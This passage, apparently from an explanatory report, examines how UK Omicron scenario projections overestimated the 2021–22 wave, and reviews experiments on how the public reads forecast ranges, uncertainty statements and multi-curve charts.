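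They also fitted the model to artificial epidemics whose true peak was on day 50. Up to day 40, the fits could reliably recover only the growth rate, and the projected peak depended heavily on the priors. With the growth rate fixed at its true value and the other parameters drawn from the original priors, the median projected peak was 233 percent of the true one. Correcting the mean of the prior for $\mu$ lowered the median to 48 percent. An analyst using a full probability distribution would still have needed to know roughly how severe the disease was.

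In England, Omicron's growth rate was about 0.4 a day higher than Delta's until around 13 December, when the difference fell to about 0.2 in all seven health service regions. Keeling and Dyson attribute this change to people becoming more cautious. In the simple model, with an infectious period of seven days and half the population susceptible, reducing the growth rate from 0.4 to 0.2 a day lowers the peak in new infections from 4.4 to 1.9 percent of the population per day.

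By one estimate, changes in behaviour, including the effects of Plan B and the school holidays, reduced transmission from about 65 percent of its pre-pandemic level to about 35 percent. Warwick's December projections had assumed 38 percent under their middle level of restrictions, roughly equivalent to closing indoor hospitality. People seem to have cut their contacts about as much as that policy would have required, without the government imposing it.

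The modellers could not have measured this in time. Christmas delayed the data from 18 December to 5 January, and people may have changed how readily they took tests or went to hospital. Keeling and Dyson later refitted the full model as if complete data had been available every five days. Even then, most of its projections captured the true peak only from 11 January, ten days after admissions had peaked. A simpler version, which gave Omicron all of Delta's characteristics except transmissibility, still overestimated the peak in mid-January.

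### Discarding scenarios in January

Warwick's next projections made better use of new data. Keeling and Dyson (2022), in *Warwick Omicron Modelling*, combined four levels of severity with five generation times (the average time between one infection and the next). They ruled out a combination, marking it grey, if half of the recent hospital counts fell outside its 95 percent prediction interval. This excluded the combination of 50 percent severity and Delta's generation time, which had a peak of over 10,000 admissions a day.

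This resembles the history matching described for the simulation JUNE, but with a much simpler rule. The test is lenient, because only about one count in twenty should fall outside a good 95 percent interval, but leniency was sensible given how disrupted the holiday data were. The surviving combinations still had no probabilities, but a planner could at least see which bad outcomes no longer fitted the evidence.

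Admission counts could not identify a single combination of severity and generation time. Warwick had estimated in December that halving the generation time would roughly halve the peak, and halving severity has the same effect. A milder virus with a long generation time can therefore produce about as many admissions as a more severe one with a short generation time. Restrictions had more effect in the model when the generation time was long. By January this difference mattered less for the peak, because infections had probably peaked in many age groups before any new restrictions could begin.

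### Whether the scenarios misled ministers

Simmons argued that the December scenarios had nearly led to an unnecessary lockdown. He mainly blamed the generation time they assumed. SPI-M-O had noted on 8 December that Omicron's rapid doubling could mean a shorter generation time than Delta's, but the projections that month still used Delta's. He also objected that the models ignored voluntary changes in behaviour, that the teams did not have to publish their code, and that ministers saw results from only a few of the groups that contributed to SPI-M-O.

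The criticism of the generation time is fair, but it explains only part of the error. Halving the generation time would have lowered Warwick's projected peak from 13,600 admissions a day to about 6,800, still more than three times the recorded peak. Simmons reports that a January scenario with 50 percent severity and a generation time about a third shorter peaked at 5,000. Leaving out voluntary behaviour probably contributed at least as much to the error. Simmons also found that the Warwick scenario with 10 percent severity matched admissions best, though he noted that nobody thought Omicron was that mild. Such a match can be misleading, because the implausibly low severity made up for faults elsewhere.

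The modellers reply that their projections were "what if" scenarios, not forecasts. SPI-M-O had warned ministers against relying on the precise numbers and advised them to give more weight to conclusions that were consistent across models. Warwick's report explained that a shorter generation time would reduce the peak. It also said people were "highly likely" to keep changing their behaviour as infections rose, even without new rules.

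That last warning weakens the defence. If the modellers thought people would very probably become more cautious, they did not expect the scenario with no change in behaviour to happen. No new restrictions followed, so the scenario's legal assumptions held, but its assumption about behaviour was wrong. The text discussed this problem, but ministers also needed a run that showed how much difference it could make. Warwick already had runs with restrictions strong enough to produce a similar drop in contacts. Presenting one of them as a possible result of voluntary caution would have given ministers a much better idea of what might happen if they did nothing more.

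It is harder to show that the scenarios misled anyone into a bad decision. The government decided before Christmas not to impose further restrictions, although the projections showed that hospitals could come under severe pressure. The wave turned out smaller, but this does not prove the decision was right on the evidence available, because a wave several times larger was still plausible then. The main harm may have been to the modellers' credibility, which Aaron King also worried about with the Ebola projection.

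### Projections with a better record

Warwick's earlier projections for reopening England in 2021 did better. *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, 2022) reviews six sets the team produced between February and October. Up to September, recorded hospital admissions generally fell within the 95 percent prediction intervals. The review repeats the "what if" defence but adds that projections must stay "broadly consistent with the realised epidemic" to be useful for planning. Most of the December 2021 scenarios did not meet that standard.

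Wide intervals and errors that cancelled out also improved the record of the reopening projections. The first set assumed that people would return to normal life faster than they did and that vaccines would protect them less well than they did, which biased the projected wave upwards. It also assumed a faster vaccination programme and did not foresee the Delta variant, which biased the wave downwards. The modellers assessed their own projections by eye, without calculating coverage, but openly reported where the default assumptions failed. In June, for example, only the optimistic assumptions about vaccines came close to the recorded admissions.

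Short-range projections are a stricter test because the situation has less time to change. Every week, British teams projected hospital admissions, occupied beds and deaths four to six weeks ahead, assuming policy would stay the same. An official group averaged the teams' probability distributions with equal weights, as in the simplest method used for the US hub. Manley and colleagues evaluated the results from November 2021 to December 2022. No single model consistently beat the combination, and the models with the narrowest intervals for hospital admissions most often missed the actual values.

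Even so, the combined projections performed worst during the first Omicron wave. For admissions, the error was largest in the set published on 5 January, although that set covered only two weeks. All the models tended to project too many admissions, especially near the peaks. In Australia, where modellers also issued probabilistic forecasts, *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* reports worse coverage for Omicron than for other waves, with forecast peaks about two weeks too late. Modellers in both countries assigned probabilities, but their results were still worse for a variant that differed from the one they had fitted their models to.

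### Beyond a single worst case

In Britain, much emergency planning has relied on a reasonable worst case. Warwick described its 100 percent severity projections as roughly the reasonable worst case for Omicron. Such a scenario is useful for deciding how many beds or vaccine doses to have ready, but it is a poor basis for weighing the benefits of restrictions against their harms, because it does not show what is likely or how much a policy would help if the outcome were milder.

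The name "reasonable worst case" can also make a danger look remote. In the statement accompanying the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, the chair, Heather Hallett, said that all four UK governments knew in early 2020 of a reasonable worst case in which up to 80 percent of people would catch the virus, but still failed to act with enough urgency. She called February 2020 "a lost month". By the SIR formula, an attack rate of 80 percent corresponds to an R0 of 2.0, the lowest value in Imperial's Report 9. The number of infections in the "worst case" was therefore close to what a simple model would predict if nobody did anything, and a minister who took it for an extreme possibility would have misunderstood the situation.

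The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call on the UK and devolved governments to stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and to assess a wider range. A wider range would also have helped American planners before the 2009 influenza pandemic. But having more scenarios is not enough. In December 2021 ministers had dozens, and nobody would say which deserved more weight.

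Summaries can easily leave out the uncertainty in modelled results. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) states that a lockdown a week earlier in March 2020 would have led to approximately 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. It gives no range for this figure, although the figure depends on a model of events that did not happen.

The UK Government (2026) broadly agreed with the second report in its response of 25 March and published a new Pandemic Preparedness Strategy the same day. It promised to broaden the register of experts who can advise SAGE, which may help with the complaint that ministers heard from too few modelling groups. SAGE papers and minutes will be published "as and when appropriate", and the health department will review how data and analysis inform decisions. The commitments on scientific advice do not cover how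 modellers should express uncertainty or when they should attach probabilities to their scenarios.

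## Experiments on how people read a range

Readers of a low–high range have to guess how likely the values between its ends are. Psychologists have studied what people guess, whether a range makes them trust a number less, and whether they understand a chart of many forecasts better than a single band.

### Flat or peaked in the middle

Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of how lay people picture the distribution behind a numerical range and found substantial variation. Some people regarded all values in the range as equally likely, while others thought values near the middle were more likely, roughly as in a normal distribution. The second view was more common among people who were good with numbers and when the range came with a best estimate. Adding a simple graph of the distribution made people's answers more alike.

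Both readings can be badly wrong for a pandemic projection. In the worked example, an $R_0$ between 2.0 and 2.6 led to between 10,000 and 2.6 million infectious people on day 60. A reader who thinks every number in that range is equally likely would put the chance of more than a million at 62 percent, and one who assumes a triangular distribution peaking at the midpoint would put it at 71 percent. If every value of $R_0$ is equally likely, the chance is only 17 percent, because most outcomes lie near the low end. Publishing the central run's 163,000 next to the two endpoints would at least show how lopsided the range is.

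In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) told 194 students the average annual rainfall in invented towns and gave an interval around it, such as a 95 percent chance that a year's total would be within 12 inches of the average. The students then estimated the chance that the total would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. All four intervals used implied the same normal distribution, so the correct answers were always about 38, 68 and 86 percent. The table shows how many students gave answers that best fitted each shape of distribution.

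| Stated probability of the interval | Normal | More sharply peaked | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79 | 83 | 32 |
| 75% | 78 | 68 | 48 |
| 90% | 54 | 55 | 85 |
| 95% | 38 | 62 | 94 |

Almost half the students treated all values in the 95 percent interval as about equally likely. On average, those students put the chance of a total within 6 inches of its midpoint 20 percentage points too low. Rinne and Mazzocco suggest that people struggle to estimate the probability of a narrower range from a wide interval because the wide interval's ends lie in the tails of the distribution, where few outcomes fall. Narrowing the interval from 12 to 10 inches each way lowers the probability only from 95 to 90 percent, which most people would not expect.

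Mathematical ability did not prevent the error. With the 95 percent interval, a flat shape fitted the answers of 52 percent of the students with the best test scores and 35 percent of those with the worst, though the difference could be due to chance. The classification is rough, because each shape was fitted to only three quick answers and several shapes often fitted almost equally well. Still, the results suggest that a 60 or 75 percent interval gives general readers a better idea of the distribution than the usual 95 percent one.

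### Right inside the range, wrong outside it

Once the outcome is known, the ends of a range matter far more to readers than its middle. In an experiment from Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), *The boundary effect*, 248 Americans read about two geologists who had predicted how far a flood would spread. One gave a 50 percent chance of 4 to 7 km, and the other gave a 90 percent chance of 2 to 9 km. The two forecasts closely agree, because a normal distribution with half its outcomes between 4 and 7 km has about 90 percent of them between 2 and 9 km.

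Participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, always outside the narrow interval but within the wide one or at its edge. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), they rated the wide forecast 6.1 on average and the narrow one 3.2. But a calibrated 50 percent interval misses the outcome half the time, so one miss is little evidence against it.

People take some account of the stated probability. In an earlier experiment on lava flows, the intervals had no probabilities, and 88 percent of the 250 participants thought the geologist with the narrow range was more certain. In the flood experiment, which gave probabilities, 87 percent thought the geologist with the wide range was more certain. The stated probabilities corrected participants' impression of the forecasters' confidence, but not their judgement of who had been right.

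The way people read ranges gives modellers conflicting incentives. When a forecast comes out, a narrow range without a probability looks more expert, and 87 percent of participants in the lava experiment thought it came from a more advanced model. Once the outcome is known, a wide range looks better. Readers could also have judged all four of the first LSHTM scenarios for Omicron wrong if admissions had reached 220,000, a plausible total that fell in the gaps between their intervals.

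Wording can weaken this effect. When the forecast described the upper limit as a value that "can" occur, participants considered outcomes both below and above it consistent with the forecast. "Admissions could reach 10,000 a day" therefore allows for a worse outcome, unlike "a maximum of 10,000." But a statement that is consistent with almost any outcome does little to help a hospital plan.

These participants were online volunteers who judged one invented event at a time. Someone who follows the same forecaster for years might learn to expect some outcomes to fall outside the forecaster's ranges, but the public has few chances to learn this during a pandemic.

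### What a range does to trust

Modellers and officials sometimes fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth experiment on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw either a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence explaining that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The unemployment range was a 95 percent confidence interval, but participants saw only the two bounds, without a probability. Average trust in the number was 4.5 out of 7 with the estimate alone, 4.3 with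 the range and 3.5 with the sentence. Only the sentence reduced trust by a statistically significant amount.

A third experiment, with 1,200 people, is the most relevant to bounded ranges because it tested one with no best estimate. Participants read one of eight wordings, including that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, by 116,000 with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, or by between 17,000 and 215,000. Compared with the estimate alone, adding the range barely affected trust in the number, but giving only the range lowered it by about half a point, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. This is some evidence for including a central figure, but it isn't conclusive, because the gap of about 0.4 points between the two range formats would fall just short of significance on the test used for those comparisons.

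Across the four experiments, adding a range to an estimate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. Stating the uncertainty explicitly in words lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations. The fourth experiment used a representative British sample and figures on migration, a contested subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but adding a range affected them no differently from anyone else. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article on unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent made the figure seem slightly more uncertain without reducing trust.

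*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same for Covid-19 statistics in a survey experiment with 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

An average effect close to zero can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews older research on environmental health risks, in which ranges suggested honesty and competence to between 25 and 49 percent of participants, and dishonesty and incompetence to between 8 and 20 percent. The newer experiments concerned current facts, whereas a projection of deaths is frightening and concerns the future. Van der Bles and colleagues caution that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with, and they did not test frightening subjects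 such as a person's own risk of cancer.

In their second experiment, the researchers made the unemployment range half as wide or twice as wide as the original and found no significant change in how uncertain people thought the number was. People evidently learn from a range that a figure is uncertain, but without context they can't judge whether the uncertainty is large. Trust is therefore an incomplete measure of success, because readers who understand that a projection is very uncertain should trust its central number less.

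### One band or many curves

Forecasters can also show uncertainty by drawing many possible epidemics on one chart. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) compared this with a 95 percent interval in three online studies with 1,299 Americans in total. In the first two, each participant saw 16 charts of real forecasts of US Covid-19 deaths over the next two weeks. Each chart showed either up to 15 forecasts or the interval. Participants rated how much they trusted each chart and said whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same.

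Trust rose with the number of forecasts shown and levelled off at six to nine. People trusted the simplest charts most, including the 95 percent interval and a single line without uncertainty. Yet the interval was the display most likely to lead them to predict a trend that did not match what happened.

All the charts in these two studies covered the same period, which weakens the measure of accuracy. An interval that suggested the wrong trend that November might have suggested the right one in another month. The curves in the first study also covered a wider range than the interval, so comparing the two did not isolate the effect of the format. In the second study, the researchers chose curves that roughly matched the width of the interval.

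The third study tested the probability label by showing everyone the same band, labelled as a 25, 50, 95 or 99 percent interval. For a normal distribution, labelling the band 25 percent instead of 95 percent implies a standard deviation about six times as large, so readers should have had far less confidence in where deaths would end up. But trust stayed high for the bands labelled 25 and 50 percent and did not fall in proportion to the stated probability. People in the flood experiment also gave the stated probability too little weight.

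Charts with many forecast curves have had mixed effects on readers. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2022) reported two experiments with 2,549 participants, in which charts with multiple forecasts were the most likely to change people's beliefs about their own risk and other people's. A chart of all 35 available models and a chart of six models picked by an expert both made people think the risk was higher. But in a study by Leffrang and colleagues, people who saw many curves were less willing to move their own estimates of hospital admissions towards the forecast than people who saw one line or an interval.

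*Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined understanding separately from trust. Its 440 American participants saw climate forecasts as intervals or as 9 or 22 curves. The forecasts were evenly spread, normally distributed, clustered in two groups or left as the climate models had produced them. Participants picked the drawing that matched the shape of the distribution. People who saw intervals were more likely to assume a normal distribution when there wasn't one. For evenly spread forecasts, those who saw 22 curves were 64 percentage points more likely to choose correctly than those who saw a 50 percent interval inside a 95 percent interval (95 percent credible interval 43 to 81 points).

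Readers could in principle tell these shapes apart by comparing the widths of the two bands. The inner band is about half as wide as the outer one when outcomes are evenly spread and about a third as wide when they are normally distributed. Most readers evidently did not work this out.

The test may have inflated the advantage, because the answer choices were themselves charts of curves. When Zou and colleagues also asked about a single year, using dots for the answers, the 22 curves still tended to do better, but some of the differences were too uncertain to count as evidence. Nine curves were less reliable than 22 at showing evenly spread or clustered forecasts.

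### Choosing what to show

These experiments support giving a central estimate, if the modeller has one, along with a bounded range. It helps to preserve trust and, when the range is lopsided, shows where the middle of the distribution lies. But it also encourages readers to think that values near it are the most likely, which would be misleading if it were only a midpoint, like AsiaFluCap's moderate scenario. It would then be better to explain where the two ends came from and say that the values between them have no known probabilities. This may lower trust in the numbers, but some loss is justified if the evidence is that weak.

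Modellers also need to state whether the ends of a range are limits or just the results of two runs. One of three forecasting experts interviewed by Zou and colleagues noted that people often do not know whether they are looking at "the full range of results" or a statistical summary. Another had noticed that people short of time tend to look at just one scenario, much as 1.4 million cases was the figure that made the headlines about Ebola.

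Whether readers understand a fully probabilistic display better than low and high bounds depends on what it shows. Labeling a band "95 percent" makes it look more exact and helps readers judge how confident the forecaster is, but many still misread the distribution inside it. Drawing the distribution or many possible outcomes helps them understand its shape. Individual curves also preserve the heights of the peaks, which the date-by-date bands in the Danish simulations understated. But even a clear picture of a distribution doesn't show whether the priors behind it were sensible, and readers may mistake a cluster of curves for strong evidence when the curves cluster only because the models share an assumption.

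Most of these studies tested perception, trust or simple predictions rather than decisions such as how many hospital beds to prepare. Their participants were mainly students, online volunteers and news readers, not ministers or officials. In *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) call for research that includes decision-makers, because the way scientists communicate uncertainty may change the conclusions decision-makers reach. Unlike the participants, officials can question the modellers. A modeller could also ask a minister how likely admissions are to exceed the upper figure. If the minister answers "impossible" and the figure came from a 75 percent interval, the modeller can correct the misunderstanding before the decision.
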